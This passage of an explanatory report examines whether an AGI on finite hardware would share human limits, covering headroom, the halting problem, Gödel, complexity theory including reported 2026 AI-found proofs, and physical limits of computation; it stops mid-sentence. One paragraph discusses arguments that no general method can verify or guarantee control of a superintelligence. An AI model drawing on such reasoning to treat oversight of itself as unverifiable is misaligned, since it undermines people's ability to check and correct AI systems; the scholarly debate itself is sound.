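# Do the limits on human agency also bound an AGI running on finite hardware?

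## The argument that an AGI would share human limits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a general system that far exceeds people on virtually all tasks; stricter definitions require it to exceed large groups of experts too. How far such systems could surpass people depends partly on their limits. People think largely one step at a time, know only part of what matters to a decision, and act through one body. A computer program is also limited because it runs on finite hardware, works from incomplete data, and needs machines or people to move anything in the physical world. Some writers conclude from this that an AGI could not be far more powerful than people.

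This inference, the shared-limits argument, has four steps:

1. Sequential thought, incomplete information and dependence on a body hold people back.
2. An AGI is a program running on finite hardware.
3. Such a program is also finite, also ignorant of much that matters, and also dependent on physical means.
4. Therefore an AGI could not greatly exceed people in power.

Research on human cognition supports much of step 1. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, put human working memory capacity at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second. They add that reading and calculation take a person's full attention, that people cannot carry out two deliberate tasks at once, and that acquired knowledge fades. Step 2 holds by definition and step 3 is hard to dispute. Together they exclude omnipotence, the power to bring about any outcome. But a system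 that is far from omnipotent can still be vastly more capable than a person, so step 4 needs separate support.

### How a present AI model runs

A language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots and coding agents, consists mainly of a large set of numbers called weights, adjusted during training. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips designed for fast arithmetic. The model takes in text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. It computes one new token from the tokens already present, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. An operator with more chips can load the same weights onto them to run more copies, each with the same skills and its own task.

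Latency is the time one step or one reply takes, and throughput is the total work finished per unit of time, including work done in parallel. If a model needs 20 milliseconds per token, a reply of 500 tokens takes ten seconds. If the same chips serve 200 users at once at that pace, they produce 10,000 tokens per second, but no user gets an answer any sooner. A person working alone can get more done in an hour only by doing each thing faster, while a model's operator can also run more copies of it.

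The definition of AGI affects what step 4 can mean. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks in *From AGI to ASI*, a study largely by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind. They expect the first such system to be superhuman on many tasks already, since current models are. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. If an AGI starts near the human level by definition, step 4 has to be a claim about what happens when developers run it faster, copy it or improve it.

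Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, uses "AGI" differently, reserving it for a system that can learn anything any other agent can learn. Humans fail that standard. One of his examples, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is a device that scrambles the million or so fibres of the optic nerve in a fixed random order. LeCun argues that a person fitted with it from infancy would never learn to see as well as other people do. On this definition, AGI is the same thing as superintelligence, and the shared-limits argument is false by definition. That settles little, because the same question can be asked about human-level systems. This report uses the term as Genewein and colleagues do.

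### Three claims inside the argument

The shared-limits argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- An AGI has limits.
- An AGI has the same kinds of limit as people.
- An AGI's limits lie near the human level.

A program can have the same kinds of limit as a human and still play a board game far better, but how much better depends on the game. A program that plays Go runs on finite hardware, can examine only a tiny part of the possible continuations, and makes one move per turn, just as its human opponent does. Yet MIRI's *The Problem* recounts that AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to a level above any human player in three days of training, without data from human games. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.) In noughts and crosses, a careful child can already force a draw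 every time, and no amount of computing power would let a program do better against a careful opponent.

Knowing that an AGI has the same kinds of limits as humans therefore doesn't tell us how far away those limits are. The important quantity is headroom, the distance between human performance and the point where a limit stops further improvement, which could be small. To reach step 4, the shared-limits argument needs an extra premise, roughly that systems with the same kinds of limits have limits of similar size, or that humans already perform near the limit on the tasks that confer power.

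That premise is hard to defend as a general claim. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* calls it "a bit suspicious" to assume that people have close to the maximum possible intelligence, even though the essay is about what a superintelligence could not do. Korteling and colleagues see no physical law that would prevent machines from having much more computing power and intelligence than a brain. MIRI notes that biology restricted the evolution of larger brains, because a wider birth canal would have hindered upright walking, whereas a developer can sometimes add computing power by connecting more chips. Human intelligence is therefore unlikely to be the best that physics allows, but these points do not show how much a better mind would achieve on any given task. Go is a favourable case for machines because it has fixed rules, complete information and practice games that are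 easy to generate.

Some tasks leave even a superintelligence little room for improvement. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines a superintelligent adviser to a paperclip factory and predicts mostly familiar advice, such as good equipment, economies of scale and cheap but suitable metals, because people already understand paperclip production fairly well. The gains would come from doing the same things faster and more efficiently. A defender of step 4 could try to show that most tasks resemble this one. A defender could also argue from hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers asks readers to examine claims about AGI from the standpoint of "the physical reality of computation". Unlike the observation that computers are finite, an argument of that sort at least addresses how large the limits are.

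### Human intelligence as a product of human limits

The claim that people and programs have the same kinds of limit also needs care. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to three constraints. People have limited time, because they must learn everything they know in well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has a single brain of fixed capacity, and limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. These constraints make one another worse, because limited time makes a fixed brain more of a handicap and limited communication makes it harder to use other people's brainpower.

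Griffiths then derives familiar human abilities from these constraints. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so people have strong inductive biases, which are the factors other than data that steer a learner towards a conclusion. Limited computation explains why people break problems into subgoals. For example, researchers using large amounts of computing have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions sit in a gigantic lookup table with little visible structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. Limited communication explains language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals, which let people build on work they could not have done themselves.

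He also gives the trade-off between thinking and acting a mathematical form. The classical rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility. An agent with limited resources first has to decide which computation *c* is worth carrying out, and it maximises

max over *a* of E[*u*(*x*) | *a*, *c*] − cost(*c*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the utility of outcome *x*, and the expectation E uses the probabilities that computation *c* has produced. The second term is the cost of thinking. A program on finite hardware faces the same formula, so people and programs share a kind of limit, but the size of cost(*c*) differs. When cost(*c*) falls, more computation becomes worth doing, and the best strategy may no longer resemble a human one. Griffiths mentions Go experts who found the play of new AI systems alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves.

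In Griffiths's view, machines need not work under the three constraints, because their developers can relax each one. The amount of training data depends largely on how much exists and how much a developer will pay for. AlphaGo trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers can also put more computation into a hard problem and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

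He allows for exceptions, such as the scarcity of data in cosmology and particle physics, or a program that must adapt to a new user after only a few interactions. A machine faces all three constraints at once when it has to be autonomous, general-purpose and quick to respond, like a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth. Most machines avoid this combination because engineers can usually design around it.

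Griffiths expects machines to have "a different flavor of intelligence" and does not claim that they will outperform people in general. His account weakens the shared-limits argument most on communication, where copying removes a barrier that people cannot remove. On time and computation, he shows that the available amounts can grow, which is a difference of degree. He says little about facts that no one has collected or the need to act through physical equipment, so his account does not refute those parts of step 3.

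### Walsh and Yampolskiy on where the limits lie

Two computer scientists have argued directly about how far away the limits are. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against the idea of a technological singularity, which he describes as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He did not doubt that machines would surpass people, which he thought was 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow.

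One of Walsh's six arguments is that any thinking machine must obey limits, including physical ones such as the speed of light and the uncertainty of quantum measurement. He accepts that these limits are probably much higher for electronic machines than for brains, but adds that complex systems may also have limits that no one can derive from physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an observed relation between brain size and group size in primates that puts human social groups at between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to this limit, or that the limit must be far above it.

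In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to all six arguments, several of which he had made in earlier work. He agrees that limits exist, but says they may be too far beyond practical reach to visibly affect the growth of machine intelligence. He also suggests that physical constants might change over time, or that a limit might recede faster than a machine could approach it. Those suggestions are speculative, and his reply does not depend on them. He concludes that the question is open. His earlier work also includes an example that supports the other side. Researchers have solved draughts completely, so an optimal program for it can never improve.

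The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that a machine could improve itself forever and still hit a ceiling. If the first improvement adds one half to its intelligence and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

and the machine never gets beyond twice its starting level. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series,

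1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

in which each step is also smaller than the last, yet the sum has no upper bound. Both are right about the mathematics. Shrinking gains do not by themselves imply a ceiling. But the harmonic series grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, and a machine that improved at that rate might gain little in any period that people care about. Which series is the better model is an empirical matter, and neither paper offers data on it.

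Another dispute is over the value of speed. Walsh, adapting an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, though he grants that this is speculation until someone can simulate a dog accurately. Walsh seems right that speed multiplies the abilities a system has and does not guarantee new ones. But this is a weaker objection to an AGI, which by definition already has human-level abilities across most cognitive tasks. A person who could do a year's work in a day would have an enormous advantage even without any new kind of thought.

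Neither writer measures how far humans are from a ceiling, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so for intelligence as a whole. It is easier for particular tasks. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI ported a codebase of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This result doesn't show where a final ceiling is, but it is evidence against the idea that human working speed is close to one.

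### The advantages and limits of digital intelligence

Genewein and colleagues put both sides of the question into two lists. The first contains six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power can speed up a chain of steps or allow more steps side by side.
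- **Working memory and memorisation.** Programs can hold far more material than people, and current systems have memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Substrate independence.** A program can move to newer, faster or more efficient hardware.
- **Lossless replication.** Operators can copy a system along with its memory, keep backups, and start or stop copies as needed.
- **Sharing of experience.** Systems can store, exchange and replay records of what they have done, and identical systems can even pool the raw adjustments that learning produces.

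All six grow with more computing power, so the authors expect the gap between people and machines to widen, with three qualifications. Watching a recording of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. Analogue computation, which brains are often said to use, could in principle consume less energy. People's narrow communication channel may have forced them to form useful abstractions that a machine with a wider channel would have less need to develop.

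The second list sets out why a superintelligence would be "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful".

| Limit | What it covers, according to Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the maximum speed and density of computation |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather take as long as they take, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them |
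| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space or energy; others take time, energy and materials to build |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict both prediction and control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems demand more computation than any practical machine can supply, although good approximate answers are often much cheaper |
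| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, and some statements have no proof within a given formal system |

Almost everything in the table also applies to people, so it is good evidence that AGI and humans face the same kinds of limit. The listed advantages are differences in amount, namely speed, memory and number of copies. A reader could easily accept step 4 after seeing only the table, or believe that an AGI would be close to omnipotent after seeing only the advantages.

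Genewein and colleagues warn against drawing concrete forecasts from the list of limits. It is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. None of these obviously breaks a law of physics or logic, but none is certain to be achievable. They also note that fundamental limits may be much looser than the practical limits of real systems. For example, if a data centre runs out of electricity long before it nears a physical bound on computing speed, that bound is no guide to what the data centre can do.

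### A test for each limit

General statements about finite machines cannot decide the matter, so each limit needs its own examination. Three questions do most of the work:

1. Does the limit apply to a program at all, or only to brains and bodies?
2. How much headroom does it leave above human performance?
3. When is it binding, meaning that a task reaches this limit before any other, so that it sets the result?

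The answer to the third question can change as a system improves. Suppose a team of chemists needs a month to design a drug and another year to test it on patients. A program that designed the drug in an hour would be several hundred times faster than the chemists, but the project would still take twelve months, down from thirteen, because the trial would now be the binding limit. If a precise enough simulation could replace part of the trial, the binding limit would change again, perhaps to computing power or the quality of the simulation's data.

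## Limits of logic and computation

Logic and complexity theory set the firmest limits on what a program can do, because faster hardware does little or nothing to relax them. Both kinds of limit apply to an AGI. Their importance depends on how often they affect useful tasks and whether people can get past them.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input and correctly determines which will happen. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. His proof, in modern form, supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

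1. Suppose a program H takes any program P and any input, and always outputs "halts" or "runs for ever" correctly.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given a program P, D applies H to the case where P receives its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

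Greater intelligence does not remove the limits of logic and computation. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) names only two things he is confident no machine will ever do: break the laws of physics and compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is the simple mathematical model of a computer that Turing used in his proof.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular cases are easy. A program that only prints one word halts, and one that counts upwards with no stopping rule does not. For some programs, the answer depends on hard mathematics. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and stop if it finds one. It runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Turing's proof does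 not rule out a mathematician or a machine settling that case.

Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *b* bits of memory has at most 2^*b* different states. If a program runs for more than 2^*b* steps without stopping or receiving new input, the computer must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. A larger machine could therefore determine whether a program on a smaller one will halt by running the program and counting steps. But a single kilobyte of memory allows about 2^8000 states, far more than any machine could step through, so the obstacle on finite hardware is the amount of computation required.

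The halting problem also comes up in the debate about controlling AI, as a limit on the people checking the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no general method can guarantee control of a superintelligence, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Fox disputes this because he finds that Rice's theorem, the standard extension of Turing's result, does not cover every trait that people might want to verify in a machine. He also allows that proofs about particular systems may be possible, and a developer checking one machine does not need a method that works for all of them.

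### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it slightly in 1936. It applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- A program can list F's axioms.
- F is strong enough to prove basic facts of arithmetic.
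- F is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For every such system there is a statement of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.

A slightly weaker version follows from the halting problem. Suppose that F proves only true statements and settles every question of the form "does program P halt on input *x*?". Then a program could solve the halting problem by generating F's proofs one after another until it reached the answer. Since no program can solve the halting problem, F must leave some of these questions open.

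A statement that one formal system leaves open may have a proof in a stronger system, although the stronger system will leave other statements open. Gödel's theorem therefore does not identify a truth that nobody could ever prove, and both mathematicians and programs can adopt new axioms. The theorem also allows a single system to settle most of the questions that mathematicians ask. Practical tasks such as designing a drug or debugging software rarely depend on a statement that the usual axioms leave open, so Gödel's theorem is seldom what limits them.

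### Problems that take too many steps

Computation time is a more common obstacle. A problem is in the class P if a program can always solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is a major open question in mathematics, and most researchers expect that they differ.

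A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Checking one choice of values is quick, but there are 2^*n* possible choices. Every other problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard.

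Suppose a computer tries every combination of values for a set of two-valued variables, at a billion steps per second. With 50 variables it needs 2^50 steps, about 1.1 million billion, which take 13 days. With 100 it would need about 40 trillion years. The table shows the largest problem that computers of different speeds can finish in 13 days, for this search and for a task that needs only *n*² steps.

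| Steps per second | Largest *n* if the task needs 2^*n* steps | Largest *n* if the task needs *n*² steps |
|---|---|---|
| One (a tireless person) | 20 | About 1,000 |
| One billion | 50 | About 34 million |
| One billion billion | 80 | About 1 trillion |

Each billionfold gain in speed adds only 30 variables to the search, while on the easier task it multiplies the manageable size by more than 30,000. A much faster machine therefore has little headroom on some tasks and a great deal on others. (Even a problem in P can gain little from extra processors if its steps depend on one another.)

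On problems like 3-SAT, an AGI would gain more from finding better algorithms than from running old ones faster. The best known 3-SAT algorithms with a guaranteed running time need roughly 1.31^*n* steps for *n* variables. Ignoring overheads, the computer that managed 50 variables in 13 days could use one of these to manage nearly 130 in the same time, which is more than the billionfold faster machine can manage by trying every assignment.

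### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Turing's and Gödel's results are theorems, but many of the limits in complexity theory are conjectures, and AI systems seem to have overturned one of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to *n*. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that does better. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

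2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where O(…) hides a constant factor. This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it grows faster than *n*^0.99, or any other power of *n* below the first, so the algorithm is nowhere near polynomial and leaves open whether P equals NP.

Brunner and colleagues accept the refutation, while Genewein and colleagues list the results as "candidate refutations". Software has checked both proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one that still refutes ETH. The news site Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that no human had yet confirmed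 either proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted a shorter, 18-page proof whose main ideas they describe as their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively.

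The practical limit has hardly changed. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how many variables a problem needs before the new algorithm overtakes the best older ones. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, while the observable universe contains around 2^266 atoms. He argues that the obstacle lies in the structure of the method, so better constants would not make it usable.

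The theory also needs fewer changes than the announcements might suggest. Brunner and colleagues show that an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, supports many of the same lower bounds with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For finding the shortest tour through *n* points on a plane, ETH ruled out any exact algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than √*n*, and the older conjecture still rules out exponents such as *n*^0.49.

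An internal Claude model may also have proved a new limit. Anthropic has published a paper, credited to the model, that claims to prove Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the permanent, which NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes as a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The conjecture states that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid. If the proof is right, this limit applies to every future machine that calculates in this way, however intelligent. The proof has been checked with Lean, a proof-checking program, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked it.

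### Why hard problems often have usable answers

NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, and many useful tasks require neither. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, is NP-hard. Yet in 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues solved a case with 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Their program found a route, then proved that no shorter one existed by ruling out huge groups of routes at a time. The computation was feasible, though it took the equivalent of about 136 years on one processor of the period.

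Finding a route slightly longer than the shortest one takes far less computation. When the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour, a fast algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. Methods without such a guarantee usually get much closer to the shortest route. A delivery company whose route is one percent longer than the shortest has little to gain from an exact solution.

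Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem involves three different variables, setting the variables at random meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, because each condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of its variables' values. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even for problems where some choice meets every condition. This result again concerns the worst case. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT solvers to check chip designs with very large numbers of variables, because these problems have a structure the solvers can exploit.

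Sometimes typical cases are hard too. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and its designers pick numbers that are hard to factor. As far as anyone knows, an AGI on ordinary computers could not break such encryption by thinking harder. Fox notes that quantum computers offer an efficient way to factor, so this limit depends on the machine. An intruder who cannot break the encryption may also be able to steal the key.

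### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that these theorems restrict machines but not people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known version of the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). For any consistent formal system F, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true exactly if F cannot prove it. F cannot prove this sentence, so it is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see this, but a machine that reasons according to F cannot prove the sentence. Since this works for any consistent F, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no machine can match the human mind.

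The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the mathematician knows only that if F is consistent, then the sentence is true. F can usually prove this conditional too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and nobody has a general way to find that out. Consistency would be especially hard to establish for a system complex enough to reproduce everything a mathematician believes. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his system were truths of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

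Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could then establish with certainty. But this replaces actual people with an ideal mathematician who eventually corrects every mistake, and whether human reasoning could do that is part of the dispute.

Penrose also suggests that brains exploit physical processes that no computer can simulate. This conflicts with the widely held physical Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical process can. Fox supports the thesis by arguing that quantum mechanics appears to underlie all physical processes, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. The thesis is unproven, and a future theory of physics could overturn it. But if it holds, it applies to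 brains as well as machines.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They claim that the only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. The brain is a complex system, they argue, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They expect that overcoming this obstacle would take a greater discovery than calculus. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

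Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith conflate two senses of "cannot" when they say that complex systems cannot be modelled completely. The epistemic sense is that nobody currently knows how to do it, and the logical sense is that no method could exist. They claim the logical sense and cite the halting problem as an example of it, but they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence is mostly the failings of existing methods and the opinions of eminent physicists that a breakthrough is impossible.

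Rapaport also questions whether an AGI would need a complete model of the brain. An AGI only has to perform within the range of human ability, and it can do so by different means. People themselves act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, so requiring perfect prediction would rule out human intelligence too. Even if complete modelling were as hard as the hardest problems in NP, some cases might still be solvable, as they are for the travelling salesman problem. Rapaport thought that the language models of the time lacked real understanding, but he saw no proof that what they lacked was beyond computation.

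The weakest step in the argument is the claim that emulation is the only route to general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith consider alternatives and reject them, but developers already train language models without a predictive model of the brain. This does not make the models generally intelligent, but it shows that a program can acquire difficult cognitive skills without emulating the brain.

### The distance beneath a common ceiling

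Neither argument supports the view that an AGI could exist but would share human limits. Lucas and Penrose deny that people and machines have the same limits, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that an AGI could exist at all. If both arguments fail, the theorems of Turing and Gödel limit people and programs alike, but they imply nothing about how much human and machine abilities differ within those limits.

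The Riemann Hypothesis shows how much can be possible within these limits. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checking programs. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's colleagues then cut it to about 76,000 lines, and that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and MIT obtained favourable results when they checked it. The proof still awaits formal recognition and a complete account that mathematicians can readily follow. If it stands, a program that searches for a counterexample will never halt,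 which settles a case of the halting problem that had been open for 167 years.

It is less clear how large a gap this reveals between people and machines. Alpöge worked with Claude, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person could reach this result too, and the machine's main advantage on this problem was speed. The same article cautions that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each step of an answer.

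## Energy, speed and supply of hardware

Every computation needs matter and time, and on ordinary computers it also needs energy. Physics limits all of these for brains as well as machines. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) treats living things as systems that compute and lists the same physical constraints for biology and technology. But brains and machines differ in how close they come to these limits, and in how much matter and energy they can use.

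### Landauer's minimum energy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that a machine that erases one bit, a single 0 or 1, must give off heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the reasoning. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so information that a computer discards must go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary chips discard information all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, and the output does not reveal which pair it was.

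Landauer's principle also limits how fast a system with a given power supply can erase information. In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) divides the power *P* by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which gives a maximum rate of *P* / (*kT* ln 2) bits per second. Li builds a speculative theory of meaning on this bound, but the bound follows from Landauer's principle alone. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, 50 million times as much power, could erase up to 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second.

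Landauer's minimum does not apply to reversible steps, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation using only such steps. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy, but ordinary chips are not reversible. Lloyd adds that any real computer makes errors and must use energy to remove them.

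### How much a kilogram of matter could compute

Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on the speed of computation in 1962. A mass *m* can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits per second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. This gives about 1.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, and he bases his own limit on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least *h*/4*E* to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most

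4*E*/*h* operations per second.

If a one-kilogram computer could use all its mass as energy, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors does not change the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

No one expects to build such a machine. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and calculates that even with a very low error rate it would take in and give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives limits below Lloyd's main figure, a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

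These corrections make no practical difference. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times per second. Even if every transistor switched on every tick, the chip would perform only 1.5 × 10^20 switches per second, about 20 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on storage. A system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

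*I* = 4π²*RE* / (*hc* ln 2) bits.

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same mass and volume is much lower, about 2 × 10^31 bits. The brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, so it would store only about 10^17 bits even at 100 bits per synapse.

### The speed of light

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, or 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock. Unlike the bounds on energy and storage, this limit already affects the design of computers, because parts that exchange data on every tick must sit close together. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A message between two cities 10,000 kilometres apart therefore takes about a tenth of a second to get there and back, however intelligent the programs at each end are.

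A larger computer can do more in total, but its parts take longer to exchange results. Scharf and Witkowski give the extreme example of a "Dyson Brain", a hypothetical computer built around a star. If it were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would need more than 16 minutes to cross it.

Signals take much longer to cross a brain than to cross computer hardware of the same size. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. In the same time, a signal in optical fibre covers 300 kilometres. An operator could therefore spread a program across several cities within that distance, and signals between its parts would take no longer than signals between opposite sides of a brain.

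### A brain and a chip compared

Most of the H100 figures below come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the standard technology for making computer chips. Newer chips are faster and more efficient, but if energy efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years, the trend the paper reports, chips in late 2026 should be only two or three times as efficient as the H100.

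| | Human brain | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | 700 watts |
| Operations per second | Estimates from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP | About 10^15 FLOP, at 16-bit precision |
| Switching speed | A neuron can fire about 100 times per second | A transistor can switch in about 100 trillionths of a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in fibre between machines; slower in the chip's own wires |

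The least certain entry is the number of operations a brain performs. In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith estimated it in four ways:

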